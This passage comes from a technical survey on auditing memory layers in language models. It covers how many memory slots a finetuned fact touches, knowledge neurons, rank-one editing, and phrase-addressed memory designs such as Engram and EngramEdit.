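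Neuron 221 was typical, as the annotated neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns each across four collections. Annotators found a pattern in the top ten sentences for 80% of the neurons, but also for 82% of random directions. In sets of ten random sentences, both annotators saw a pattern 14% of the time, and only one did in another 38%. A single annotator would therefore report a pattern in about a third of random sets, which casts some doubt on the labels in Geva and colleagues' study.

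Bolukbasi and colleagues explain the illusion by the geometry of the vectors. Each collection of sentences occupies its own region of the space, and sentences close to one another tend to be similar. The sentences furthest along any direction within one collection are therefore likely to be close together and share a theme. The same could easily happen with queries. The queries that best match a key are probably close together, so the texts that produced them will resemble each other even if the slot does something more general.

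One way to guard against this illusion is to use several corpora, as Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend, or one mixed corpus. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) used The Pile, a large corpus assembled from many smaller ones, and its sets of trigger examples came from at least two of them. The paper concedes that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its maximum activation only in one kind of text.

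Memory slots are less likely than BERT neurons to suggest a false theme when the corpus lacks the relevant texts. Every BERT neuron has a value for every sentence, so it always has a top ten, even if the corpus contains nothing it responds to. A memory layer reads nothing from most slots at most tokens, so a slot may have no trigger examples at all if the relevant texts are missing. But each head has to read 32 slots at every token, so on unfamiliar text it may read slots that match poorly, and these reads will also appear in the log. The softmax weights hide poor matches because they always sum to one, so an auditor who suspects such reads should check the raw scores.

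### Triggers that the corpus does not contain

An empty list is still a problem, and likely a common one, because the finetuning procedure favors slots that ordinary text rarely retrieves. With 128 reads per token and about a million slots, each slot is read once every 8,192 tokens on average, but the reads are very uneven. In one of Lample and colleagues' million-slot models, about a fifth of the slots were never read on a test set of 5,000 news articles.

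A larger corpus helps with moderately rare slots. If the layer reads a slot in 3 of 1,000 background batches of 4,096 tokens each, collecting reads from 25 separate batches would take about 34 million tokens, well below the 200 million that Ye and colleagues used. But if the update taught the model a secret phrase, ordinary text may contain nothing close to it, however large the corpus.

The auditor can also generate texts instead of searching for them. *Fluent dreaming for language models* (2024) describes a method that repeatedly replaces tokens in a prompt to raise a neuron's activation while keeping the prompt reasonably fluent. For a neuron in the Pythia-12B model that responds to the word "example", the method produced a variety of phrases with that word, misspellings such as "exmaple", and the Spanish "ejemplo". It also produced odd strings that probably exploit quirks of the network,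 including one that contained "example f.ie.". For a memory slot, the method would raise the slot's score minus the score of the 32nd-best slot, since the layer reads the slot once that difference is positive. The auditor would then have to judge whether the generated texts resemble anything a user would write.

Product keys may offer another way to find inputs that retrieve a slot, although this is untested. Even if a slot has no reads in the log, its two half-keys will usually have matched many tokens. Each half-key ranks among the best 32 in its list at about 3% of tokens on average, or roughly 31,000 times in a million tokens. An auditor could collect trigger examples for each half separately, describe them, and then write texts that combine the two descriptions. This will not work if the halves have no describable themes.

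The difficulty would largely disappear if each slot carried a record of the text that last changed it. Zhao and Jones can keep such a record because their memory layer writes to its slots as it reads a text. For every slot the model retrieves, they can show the token it was stored under, the token it predicts and the surrounding passage. In one test, they hid an identifier and a six-digit number in a long text and asked the model for the number. The model retrieved 16 slots, most of them from the right passage, and together they gave the correct answer. Even with a perfect record, reading only one slot could have led to the wrong passage. Sparse memory finetuning could keep a similar record during training, but an auditor who has only the changed slots would not have it.

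### Reads that the strongest examples hide

Trigger examples show the strongest reads, but most reads are weak. The 32 weights in each head sum to one, so they average about 0.03, and at most three of them can exceed 0.25. For example, a slot might have 30 reads at a weight of 0.5 and 3,000 at 0.02. Its 25 trigger examples would all come from the first group and might share a clear theme. But the strong reads add up to a weight of 15 and the weak ones to 60, so the theme would cover only a fifth of what the slot contributes.

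In other networks too, the inputs that activate a unit most strongly can be unrepresentative of the rest. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, found that the highest activations account for a very small share of a neuron's causal effect, and that the inputs causing weaker activations are often very different from the top inputs and hard to predict from them. In the Pythia-12B neuron from the work on fluent dreaming, activations above 5 nearly always came from phrases about examples, but many unrelated prompts produced activations up to 5. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports significantly lower description scores on randomly chosen text fragments than on a mixture that included the most strongly activating fragments.

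What an auditor is looking for can also appear only in weak reads. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024) describes a model whose known bias appeared in examples from the middle of the activation range but not in those with the highest activations. A slot that is mostly about British sitcoms might also respond more weakly to a particular brand name, and the update might have used that weaker response.

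This objection is the easiest to answer because the log already contains the weak reads. The auditor can draw examples at random, with probability proportional to their weight, instead of taking the top 25. In the invented slot, 25 draws would give about 20 weak reads and 5 strong ones. The resulting description will often be messier. Oikarinen and Weng suggest describing a neuron as a weighted sum of several concepts, and they test such descriptions by predicting activations on new inputs. A slot's description could have a large weight on sitcoms, a smaller one on pets, and a remainder that no concept explains.

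## How many slots does one new fact touch?

An auditor who can describe a single slot still has to decide how many slots to describe. One accurate description would be enough if a single slot held the whole fact, but it would reveal almost nothing if several hundred slots each held a small share. Published figures for a single fact range from 25 slots to 100,000, mostly because they count different things.

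### Four counts for the same fact

For each fact, Lin and colleagues count the slots that the layer reads on the batch and the slots that the procedure changes. They also count the core set, which is the slots that every paraphrase and the test question retrieve, and find the smallest number of changed slots at which the model answers correctly.

An invented batch of two paraphrases shows how these counts come apart. Suppose the procedure may change three slots.

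| Slot | First paraphrase | Second paraphrase | Question | Ordinary text | In the core set | Changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | read | read | read | nearly always | yes | no |
| B | read | read | read | rarely | yes | yes |
| C | read | read | read | rarely | yes | yes |
| D | read | read | not read | rarely | no | yes |
| E | read | not read | read | rarely | no | no |
| F | not read | read | not read | often | no | no |

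The layer reads all six slots on the batch. The procedure changes three of them, B, C and D. The core set also has three slots, A, B and C, but only B and C are in both. Training B alone might be enough for a correct answer.

Lin and colleagues use the core set to find the slots that represent the "semantic" content the texts share, but the set also includes slot A, which qualifies only because the layer reads it on nearly any text. The definition doesn't correct for this, unlike the TF-IDF score that selects the slots to train.

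The definition also leaves out useful slots, because a slot is excluded if even one paraphrase fails to retrieve it. Suppose each text about a fact retrieves some slot with probability 0.95, independently of the others. The slot is in the core set with probability 0.95¹¹ = 0.57 for ten paraphrases and the question, and 0.95⁶⁵ = 0.04 for 64 paraphrases and the question. The size of a core set therefore depends partly on how many paraphrases the researchers wrote.

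In the real experiments, the procedure changes 500 slots for a fact and 10,000 for a paragraph of a document. Typical core sets have 100 to 500 slots. A batch holds 64 paraphrases of about 20 tokens each, and each token makes 128 reads, so a batch makes roughly 164,000 reads, many of them of the same slots. Lin and colleagues put the number of slots read per batch at 1,000 to 100,000 in one passage and at 1,000 to 1,000,000 in another, where their formula counts repeated reads. They also give the reads per token as 1,024, although 32 slots for each of four heads makes 128. This error would inflate an estimate of total reads eightfold, but it should not affect the core sets, which come from comparing the slots that the texts retrieved.

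### Three facts with published counts

Lin and colleagues give the size of the core set and the number of slots "needed to answer" for three facts:

| Fact | Core set | Slots needed | Slots needed as a share of the core set |
|---|---|---|---|
| The length of the swimmer Michelle Smith-de Bruin's ban (four years) | 477 | 25 | 5% |
| The name of the cat in *Rising Damp* (Vienna) | 169 | 25 | 15% |
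| The first US-born winner of golf's British Open (Walter Hagen) | 193 | 100 | 52% |

The size of a core set is a poor guide to how many slots training has to change, since the fact with the largest core set was among the easiest to teach. Lin and colleagues report that most questions require changing far fewer slots than the core set contains.

The figure of 25 is probably only an upper limit, because 25 was the smallest update size Lin and colleagues tried in their sweep (25, 50, 100, 200, 500 and 1,000 slots). If the counts in the table come from the same sweep, the ban and the cat needed at most 25 slots, possibly far fewer, and the golfer needed between 51 and 100.

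Twenty-five is the smallest setting at which the slots chosen by TF-IDF were sufficient. Those particular slots may not have been needed, since a different set of 25 might have worked too. A worse ranking rule would raise the number. For example, ranking by read count alone reduced learning more at 50 slots than at 500.

### The cat in *Rising Damp*

The core set for the cat has 169 slots, so if the procedure changes 500 slots, at least 331 of them, about two thirds, lie outside it. An auditor who picked changed slots at random would therefore mostly pick slots that the question or at least one paraphrase doesn't retrieve. Some of these may still help, since a slot is outside the core set even if only one of the 64 paraphrases fails to retrieve it. Others, like slot D in the invented batch, do nothing for this question but might matter for one worded differently.

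The core slots can't all act at a single token either. The layer reads at most 128 different slots per token, so 169 core slots must be spread over at least two tokens, and the 477 core slots for the swimmer's ban over at least four. The model predicts "Vienna" at the last token before the answer. Core slots that it reads only at earlier tokens must affect that prediction through later attention steps, so their token lists may look like noise.

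The wording of the paraphrases also matters. In "Rising Damp features a notable feline character named Vienna", the model has already seen the title when it has to predict the name. In "A cat named Vienna appeared in the TV series Rising Damp", it has seen only "A cat named". Training on the second sentence raises "Vienna" in slots that the layer reads for named cats in general, so the update might also make the model slightly more likely to call other cats Vienna. An auditor who found such a slot might conclude that the update was about cats' names, which would be only partly right.

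### How quickly the table fills up

Five hundred slots are only 0.05% of the table, but even 25 slots contain 25,600 numbers. Picking one name from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens takes about 17 bits, less than one of those numbers can usually store. The number of changed slots is therefore a very poor measure of how much the model learned.

The number of slots each fact changes affects how often updates collide. If each fact's 500 slots were drawn at random from the table, a thousand facts would change about 38% of all slots, and more than a fifth of those would change at least twice. Collisions should be more common in practice, because related facts retrieve related slots.

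In the document experiment, Lin and colleagues split the Wikipedia pages cited for 100 questions from SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, into 1,824 chunks of about a paragraph each. One training step per chunk, at 10,000 slots per step, makes about 18 million updates in a table of about one million slots, an average of 17 per slot. If the slots were chosen at random, fewer than one would be expected to remain unchanged. In practice, the selection rule avoids slots that ordinary text uses heavily, and chunks of the same article probably share many slots, so some slots will have changed dozens of times and others never. To tell apart the updates to one slot, the developer would have to save the changed rows after every step.

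### Slot budgets in the Michigan replications

Four researchers at the University of Michigan tried the method on Qwen-2.5-0.5B in two papers from 2026. In the earlier one, Goyal and colleagues do not state how many slots each step changed, and they report their results only in graphs and words. Sparse finetuning on a thousand TriviaQA questions reached a strong score within a few hundred steps, while full finetuning improved the score little and made the model worse at mathematical word problems. After training on TriviaQA, the model kept more of its performance on Natural Questions with TF-IDF selection than with the Kullback–Leibler rule. When the new material came from SimpleQA, the Kullback–Leibler rule was more stable.

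Gupta and colleagues change 512 of the 16,384 slots in each layer at each step. That is 3.1%, more than 60 times the share that Lin and colleagues change for a fact, but those slots have to cover 16 exam questions instead of one fact. Each layer makes 64 reads per token. If a question has about 100 tokens, a batch makes about 100,000 reads in each layer, or more than six per slot. In a table this small, few slots can be specific to any one question.

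| Method | Numbers changed per step | Medical exam | TriviaQA | Perplexity on Wikipedia text (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | none | 34.4% | 25.6% | 13.1 |
| Sparse, Kullback–Leibler rule | 1.38 million | 36.9% | 25.2% | 12.7 |
| The same, with adjustable memory strength | 1.38 million | 37.8% | 22.3% | 13.1 |
| LoRA | about 9 million | 39.0% | 19.3% | 15.5 |
| Full finetuning | about 494 million | 39.8% | 16.3% | 18.9 |

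The methods that change more numbers per step learn more and forget more. Over the whole run, though, sparse training can change all 44 million numbers in the value vectors, nearly five times as many as LoRA trains, and it still forgets less. Gupta and colleagues suggest that this is because a LoRA update affects every input, whereas a changed slot affects only the inputs that retrieve it.

The two papers also use the name "Kullback–Leibler rule" for slightly different scores. Goyal and colleagues compute a slot's background share from the number of background batches that retrieved it, while Gupta and colleagues use the number of reads. Gupta and colleagues think their version keeps selecting the same heavily read slots, while TF-IDF selects a wider range. If so, two runs with the same budget per step could differ in how many slots they change overall.

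### Why the sum differs from its parts

Even an exact list of the slots behind an answer would not show what each one contributes. Suppose a layer reads three slots with equal weights, and their value vectors give these token scores:

| | Vienna | Paris | Budapest | Tom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First slot | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Second slot | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Third slot | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Average | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

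The layer's top token is "Vienna", although no slot ranks it first. An auditor who read only the first entry of each slot's list would see two other cities and a cat's name.

Geva and colleagues found that in ordinary feed-forward layers, the output's top token usually differs from the top token of every individual row. The exceptions were often easy cases, as 43% of them had fewer than five tokens of input. They suggest that single rows may store very common patterns whole, while all other patterns depend on combinations of rows.

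The layer's output then combines with the residual stream in much the same way. When a feed-forward layer changed the model's leading candidate for the next word, the new candidate was usually a compromise that neither the layer nor the residual stream had ranked first, and rarely the layer's own top token. Geva and colleagues examined 100 such changes in the last layer. In 66 of them, the new word was unrelated in meaning to the old one, as when "people" became "same". They conjecture that the layer works partly by suppressing the leading candidate, which lets another replace it.

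A memory layer reads at most 128 slots per token, far fewer than the hundreds of active rows in Geva and colleagues' layers, so a single slot may dominate its output more often. Nobody seems to have measured this. Slots changed at the same token are pushed in the same direction, so their value changes should at least be more alike than unrelated rows are.

### Knowledge neurons

Some researchers have argued that a handful of feed-forward rows is enough to account for a fact. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, studied BERT, which has 12 layers of 3,072 rows, on fill-in-the-blank prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is". They scored each row, or neuron, by

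score = a × ∫₀¹ P′(s·a) ds

where a is the neuron's activity on the prompt, P is the probability of the right answer as a function of that activity, P′ is its slope, and s runs from 0 to 1. They approximated the integral in 20 steps. Since only one neuron's activity varies in this formula, the integral works out to P(a) − P(0), the amount of probability that would disappear if the neuron were silent.

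For each prompt, they kept the neurons that scored at least 20% of the highest score, then narrowed these to the ones shared by most paraphrases of the fact. The result is nearly the core set, except that a neuron did not have to appear for every paraphrase. This left 4.13 neurons per fact on average. Their method largely determined this number, because they started by requiring a neuron to appear for 70% of the paraphrases and adjusted this threshold until the average for each relation fell between two and five.

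Silencing these neurons cut the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activity raised it by 31%. The 29% drop is partly expected, because the score used to select the neurons measures the effect of silencing them. Two facts of the same type, such as two capitals, shared an average of 1.23 of these neurons, and two facts of different types shared almost none. To change a fact, Dai and colleagues subtracted the old answer's word vector from the neurons' value vectors and added eight times the new answer's. The new answer became the model's top prediction 34.4% of the time, compared with 0% when they changed random neurons.

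Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, applied the same search to grammar. They found one neuron in BERT for the singular words "this" and "that" and another for the plural "these" and "those". By the same measures, these rules were about as localised as facts. Silencing the plural neuron lowered the probability of plural words in general, but also of "scattered", which is not plural but tends to appear with plural nouns. The intervention reversed the model's choice between the right and wrong forms in at most 5.2% of cases. They conclude that such neurons store patterns in how words occur together, and that calling these patterns knowledge is an oversimplification.

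A sharper objection comes from *Darkness Visible* (2026), which repeated Dai and colleagues' search on 20 prompts in one layer of a language model. On average, 7.3 of the 20 top-scoring neurons for a prompt belonged to a fixed group of 27, compared with 0.18 expected by chance. The same few neurons came up for nearly every prompt, whether the answer was "Paris" or "Jupiter". Silencing the top 20 raised the probability of the right answer by 8 percentage points. The paper suggests that these neurons direct the flow of information, so changing them has large effects although they store no particular fact. The core set is open to the same error because it can also include slots that the layer uses for everything.

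### How widely models spread the facts they already know

Later papers differ on how many neurons a fact involves. *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) argues that facts can be scattered over many neurons, some contributing very little, and that the features of a sparse autoencoder are easier to interpret than neurons. *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) looked in Llama-2 models for neurons tied to types of fact, such as who runs a company. Silencing more of these neurons damaged more facts, and the number needed to damage a fact varied widely, as it does between the cat and golfer examples.

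The strongest evidence for concentration comes from Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*. For each of 200 well-known people, places and other subjects, they searched Qwen2.5-7B for the neuron that was most consistently active across prompts about that subject. In 198 cases it was in the first six of 28 layers. When they multiplied the activity of Barack Obama's neuron by −3, the model's score on facts about Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.12, while its score for Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. Neurons for 131 of the 200 subjects passed this kind of test.

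Yona and colleagues also tried the reverse. They replaced the name in a question with "X", gave X the average hidden vector of many subjects, and switched on one subject's neuron. For questions the model could answer with the name present, the right answer was among its five most likely next tokens 63% of the time, compared with 1.8% when they switched on the wrong subject's neuron. The 63% is probably somewhat too high, because they chose the best strength for each subject separately. The effects were also weaker in the other six models they tested. Some neurons serve two subjects, such as Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid.

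One neuron can identify a subject without storing the facts about it. Yona and colleagues describe these neurons as points of access to circuits spread more widely through the model. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, measured how many layers those circuits need. For a prompt such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they let only some layers process the name and fed the others activity from a prompt about someone else. They then searched for a set of layers that still produced "German" but stopped doing so if any layer was removed. These sets averaged 5.9 layers in Llama 3.1 8B and 8.0 in Qwen3 8B, counting the initial token vectors as a layer. The layers were often not adjacent. In more than 80% of cases they found a second set that also worked, though they caution that the model may not normally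 use these alternatives.

Sparse memory finetuning changes only the memory layer, so no other layer can hold a backup copy of a fact it teaches. Within that layer, though, the counts suggest a similar surplus, since 25 changed slots were enough for the ban on the swimmer and the usual update changes 500. This surplus is another reason for an auditor to test slots by restoring them in groups, not one at a time.

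### Locating a fact and changing it

It seems natural that the best place to change a fact is where the model stores it. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) supported this idea with a method called causal tracing. The researcher adds noise to the vectors of the subject's name until the model no longer predicts the answer, copies one undamaged hidden state back in, and measures how much of the answer's probability returns. Averaged over many facts, restoring a state in the middle layers at the last token of the name recovered the most probability, and edits worked best there too.

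Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether tracing where a fact is stored predicts where editing it works. They traced 652 facts in the six-billion-parameter model GPT-J and edited each one at several layers. The layer accounted for 94.7% of the variation in how well an edit worked, and adding each fact's tracing result raised this only to 94.8%. At the layer editors usually choose, the correlation between tracing and success was slightly negative (−0.13). Many facts seemed to be stored outside the layers where editing works best, yet edits succeeded at nearly every layer.

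One explanation, suggested by Hochman and colleagues, is that if recalling a fact takes several steps, an edit can succeed by changing any necessary step, wherever the model stores the fact. For memory slots, this means the list of changed slots shows where the procedure wrote the new fact, but is weak evidence about where the model kept what it knew before.

The edits in these studies used ROME, short for Rank-One Model Editing, which makes a useful contrast with sparse memory finetuning. As *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) explains, ROME treats one feed-forward matrix W as a memory that turns a key into a value. It takes the vector k\* that reaches the matrix at the subject's name, finds an output v\* that would make the model give the new answer, and adds a matrix Δ so that (W + Δ)k\* is approximately v\*. In the simplest version,

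Δ = (v\* − W k\*) k\*ᵀ / (k\* · k\*)

ROME also adjusts for the vectors of other subjects, so that the edit disturbs them less. Without this adjustment, suppose W leaves vectors unchanged, k\* is (1, 2) and v\* is (3, 4). The output must change by (2, 2), and k\* · k\* is 5, so both rows of Δ are (0.4, 0.8). Every number in the matrix changes, but the edit can only move the output along the direction (1, 1), which is what "rank one" means. In a 1,000 by 4,000 matrix, a rank-one edit can change all four million numbers, although 5,000 are enough to describe it.

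A rank-one edit also affects more inputs than a slot update. It shifts the output for another input k by (v\* − W k\*) times (k · k\*)/(k\* · k\*), so it changes the output for every input whose dot product with k\* is nonzero. In the example, the output for (1, 1) shifts by 60% of the full amount, and the output for (2, −1) doesn't change. A slot update affects only texts that retrieve a changed slot.

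Both kinds of change can be narrower than the fact they were meant to teach. After Niu and colleagues used ROME to make a model output that the capital of Canada is Rome, the model still completed "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada". After another edit, it recommended a lawyer for a toothache but still a dentist for tooth pain. The core set is similarly limited because it depends on the question the researchers chose. Asking which sitcom had a cat called Vienna may retrieve different slots, and the published counts do not cover such questions.

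Although a rank-one edit changes so many numbers, it can be easier to read than an update to a few hundred slots. In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tried to recover the new answer from the edited matrix alone, without the original matrix or the prompt. They made 600 edited copies of a matrix, each with one false fact. They put these into the model one at a time, always gave it the same five meaningless tokens as input, and trained the rest of one layer until the model responded to each copy with the answer that the edit had inserted. On new ROME edits, this recovered the answer 91% to 99% of the time in four models, and 87% to nearly 100% of the time for types of fact not in the training set.

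Youssef and colleagues attribute this mainly to the strength of the edits, which make the new answer far more likely than an ordinary fact would be. Each change also lies along a single direction, so it contains nothing else that could obscure the answer. Changes to 500 slots might be as easy to read if most of them shared a few directions, but nobody has reported how many directions they span. Each edited matrix also contained only one new fact, whereas a slot in Lin and colleagues' document experiment contains the sum of 17 writes on average.

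## Can a memory be built so that its slots are readable?

An ordinary memory layer is hard to read because it compares each key with a hidden state, which mixes the current word with everything before it. To make slots more readable, designers can address them by a word or short phrase instead, restrict what a value vector may contain, or record the text used to update each slot. Several designs from 2026 use one of these methods, though mostly to make memories larger or more efficient, with readability as a side effect.

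### Single tokens as addresses

The exception is *MemoryLLM*, which researchers at Apple built to be interpretable. In an ordinary transformer, each feed-forward layer processes the residual stream, so its input changes with the context. In this design, every feed-forward layer instead receives the token's embedding, the vector that the model looks up for the token at the very start:

new vector = old vector + attention output + FF(token embedding)

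Attention works as usual, so the model can still combine words. But the feed-forward layers give the same output for "Rising" in "Rising Damp" as in "Rising prices". Each row contributes its value vector multiplied by

cᵢ = (x₀ · kᵢ) × gᵢ

where x₀ is the token's embedding after normalisation, kᵢ is the row's key, and gᵢ is a number that a gate also computes from x₀.

The vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so x₀ can take only that many values. A reader can compute cᵢ for every token and sort the tokens by it to get a complete list of what activates the row, which trigger examples from a corpus can't guarantee. An auditor could also compute the output of all 24 layers of the largest model for every token, about three million vectors, before and after an update. Comparing the two sets would show everything the update did to the feed-forward layers.

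The Apple team grouped all the tokens by their coefficients cᵢ in the first layer of a one-billion-parameter model to see how the tokens use the rows. The groups were interpretable, with clusters for punctuation marks, personal names and places. A score for how tightly the tokens cluster stayed high in all 24 layers, dipping slightly in the middle layers.

This is weaker evidence than it looks. Tokens with similar meanings tend to have similar embeddings, and similar inputs produce similar coefficients even if the keys are random, so a comparison with untrained keys would have helped. The clusters also show only which tokens use similar sets of rows, not whether any single row has a theme.

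The team found that the design performs worse than conventional models, and introduced a compromise called Flex-MemoryLLM to close the gap. Flex-MemoryLLM divides the feed-forward parameters between a part that processes the residual stream and a part that receives only token embeddings. A reader can list every input only for the second part, and nothing in the design forces a new fact to be stored there.

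### Short phrases as addresses

Engram, a memory module from Peking University and DeepSeek, uses slightly more context. It looks up the last few tokens as a phrase (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026, *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*). At the word "Damp" in "the cat in Rising Damp", a version that uses up to four tokens looks up "Rising Damp", "in Rising Damp" and "cat in Rising Damp". Each lookup returns a row of trained numbers.

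There are far too many possible phrases for each to have its own row, so Engram computes a row number from the phrase with a hash, a fixed arithmetic rule. Suppose a table has seven rows, and the tokens "Rising", "Damp", "old" and "cat" have the numbers 2, 5, 4 and 6. One possible hash multiplies the first token's number by 3, adds the second token's number, and takes the remainder after division by 7. "Rising Damp" gives 11 and "old cat" gives 18, and both leave a remainder of 4. The two phrases collide in row 4, so whatever training writes for one also affects the other.

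Engram reduces the damage from collisions by using several tables, each with a different recipe for choosing rows. If a second recipe multiplies the two numbers by 5 and 2, "Rising Damp" goes to row 6 of the second table and "old cat" to row 4. The module joins the rows from all the tables end to end, so two phrases get identical results only if they collide in every table.

The same phrase can still be useful in one context and irrelevant in another, so Engram scales what it retrieves with a gate:

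gate = σ(h · W_K e / √d)

Here h is the current hidden state, e is the joined row, W_K is a trained matrix, and d is the length of h. The module normalises h and W_K e before combining them, and σ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. Context therefore affects how strongly the module uses a row, but not which row it reads.

Unlike the token-only design, Engram improved the model. A 27-billion-parameter model with Engram scored 3.4 points higher on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, than a model with the same parameter count and computation but no Engram. Engram probably did better than the token-only design because it sits beside ordinary layers that can use context instead of replacing them all. Cheng and colleagues got the best results when they gave Engram 20% to 25% of the parameters that are inactive at any one token. Giving it nearly all of them made the model worse.

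DeepSeek has since used Engram in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. *Let the Gate Decide* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the module, which sits in blocks 2 and 15. At each token, each of these blocks reads 24 rows, eight for each phrase length from two to four tokens. The tables take up 203 gigabytes, 40% of the stored model. When Chen and colleagues set them to zero, accuracy on PopQA, a set of questions about obscure people and works, fell from 52.4% to 15.6%. The answers were still well formed but had the wrong facts, so the tables hold much of what an auditor would want to read.

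A reader who knows a row's phrase knows exactly when the model reads that row, but has to run the model to find out whether the read matters, because that depends on the gate. For the question "Who is the author of The Pianoplayers?", the gate was 0.035 at "The" and between 0.20 and 0.26 at the three tokens of "Pianoplayers". The gate can also differ greatly between reads of the same phrase. Chen and colleagues measured its energy, the sum of its squares over the model's four parallel residual streams, for a row that the model reads at "a good". The row's strongest read, in "key to a good holiday", had about 57 times the energy of its weakest, in "there is a good and clear reason". Without the top and bottom tenth of the row's reads, the energy varied by a factor of 4.4, about the same as for a typical row in block 15.

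### Recovering the phrase from a changed row

The fixed recipe has two useful consequences for an audit, though nobody seems to have tested either.

A log of which rows each text reads stays exact after any update, even in a model with several memory layers, where a log for ordinary keys would become inexact. In DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a change in block 2 can alter the gate in block 15 but not which rows block 15 reads, because those depend only on the tokens.

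Second, an auditor may be able to work backwards from rows to phrases. A single changed row doesn't identify a phrase, because many phrases lead to it. But DeepSeek's model has 99,092 distinct tokens after merging variants such as upper and lower case, which makes about 9.8 billion possible pairs, few enough for a computer to check. The auditor could run each pair through all eight recipes and keep the pairs whose eight rows all changed. If the update changed 500 rows in each of eight million-row tables, an unrelated pair would match all eight by chance with a probability of about 4 in 10²⁷.

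The auditor can find longer phrases by extending shorter ones. Only 99,092 three-token phrases end in "Rising Damp", and the same number of four-token phrases end in each of those. If training changed the rows at every position of a text, the recovered phrases would overlap, as "cat in Rising Damp" does with "in Rising Damp was". The auditor could then piece together much of the training text, apart from details such as capital letters, from the row numbers without reading the rows' contents.

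### Storing each edit under its phrase

In *EngramEdit*, Cai, Wei and colleagues (2026) taught facts to a model of this kind without changing its hashed tables. They stored each update in a separate table, indexed by the exact sequence of tokens. When that sequence occurs in a text, the model adds the stored update to what it retrieves. They chose this design to prevent collisions between edits, but it also makes searching for the phrases unnecessary, because anyone can read them in the table's index.

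To store the fact that the cat in *Rising Damp* was named Vienna, for example, the model first writes four rephrasings of the prompt. Each has different words just before the title, because those words affect which memory entries are retrieved. The researchers then look for a single vector δ that, when added to the retrieved memory at the last token of the title, makes the model answer "Vienna" to the original prompt and all four rephrasings. Finally, they divide δ among the entries for the two-, three- and four-token phrases that end at that token.

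The division minimises

(total squared distance from δ, over all wordings) + Σⱼ λⱼ |uⱼ|²

where uⱼ is the update to entry j and λⱼ is a penalty. The penalty is larger for phrases that are short or common, since unrelated texts are more likely to contain them. With the paper's settings, and without the extra penalty for common phrases, λ is 0.41 for two tokens, 0.11 for three and 0.06 for four. For one wording, "Rising Damp" receives 8% of δ, "in Rising Damp" 31% and "cat in Rising Damp" 57%, which add up to 97% before rounding. Suppose instead that there are five wordings that share only the title. "Rising Damp" now helps all five, so its share rises to 31%, and the longer phrases in each wording receive 23% and 43%.

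The 2,000 facts produced 9,253 entries in total, and each fact needed about 4.7 on average. The average is low partly because some names are long. If a name has four or more tokens, all three phrases lie inside it, so every wording leads to the same three entries.

Cai and colleagues tested the method on LongCat-Flash-Lite, a model with 68.5 billion parameters, 31.4 billion of them in its phrase tables. They used 2,000 false facts from CounterFact, a standard set for testing edits:

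| | Before editing | EngramEdit | MoEEdit, which edits feed-forward layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| New answer preferred on the edited prompt | 9.5% | 99.5% | 99.1% |
| New answer preferred on unseen paraphrases | 11.2% | 97.0% | 67.1% |
| Original answer preferred for other subjects | 86.8% | 85.2% | 63.5% |

These scores only compare two answers, the new one and the original. In a harder test, the model had to write out the answers to questions that combine several facts. When it reasoned step by step, it correctly answered 36.9% of questions that needed two facts and 15.1% of those that needed four. Its overall accuracy was nearly three times that of the best competing method.

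Cai and colleagues also checked that the entries listed for a fact are responsible for the model's new answer. After the edits, the model preferred the new answer on 5,850 of 6,000 prompts. Switching off only the entries for the relevant fact reversed that preference on 5,228 of these. Switching off the same number of other entries, with the same phrase lengths, reversed none. The test covered 2,000 facts, and an auditor would need this kind of evidence before trusting a list of changed slots.

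The failures come from the phrases used as addresses. About 2% of the unseen paraphrases contained none of the phrases stored for their fact, and these accounted for half of all failures on paraphrases. When the memory used only four-token phrases, success on paraphrases fell to 57.8%, compared with 96.4% for two-token phrases alone, while accuracy for other subjects rose from 84.5% to 87.4%. Sharing entries between facts also caused failures. After 5,000 edits, only 285 of 22,778 entries served more than one fact, but the facts that shared them accounted for 48 of the 49 failures on edited prompts.

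The list of entries shows the subject of each fact and perhaps a few words before it, but not the answer, which is somewhere in the update vectors. LongCat adds these vectors before its first layer, so they pass through the whole model before they affect a prediction, and vocabulary projection is least reliable at that point. Cai and colleagues did not try to read the answers from the vectors.

An entry for "Rising Damp" is also active whenever a text mentions the sitcom, whatever the question. The test for side effects used other subjects, so it doesn't show whether teaching the model the cat's name changed its answers about the cast. All the experiments used a model that averages the retrieved rows with the token's embedding. DeepSeek's version computes the gate partly from the row itself, so editing a row would change the gate as well as the content. Cai and colleagues derived a method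 for this case but did not test it.

### Letting context choose among a few slots

A fixed address gives the same row to "python" the snake and "python" the programming language. *MoME* (Li, Sigal and Liao, 2026) takes a middle way, with a table that has several slots for each token and a hidden state that determines which ones the model uses. The largest model has 12 slots per token and a memory in 12 layers. In each of these layers, 12 attention heads each pick two of the 12 slots, so the model selects slots in 144 places.

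This splits the address into the token, which anyone can read, and a part that depends on context. To interpret a key, a reader only has to explain why a head selects one of 12 slots over another when the word is "bank".

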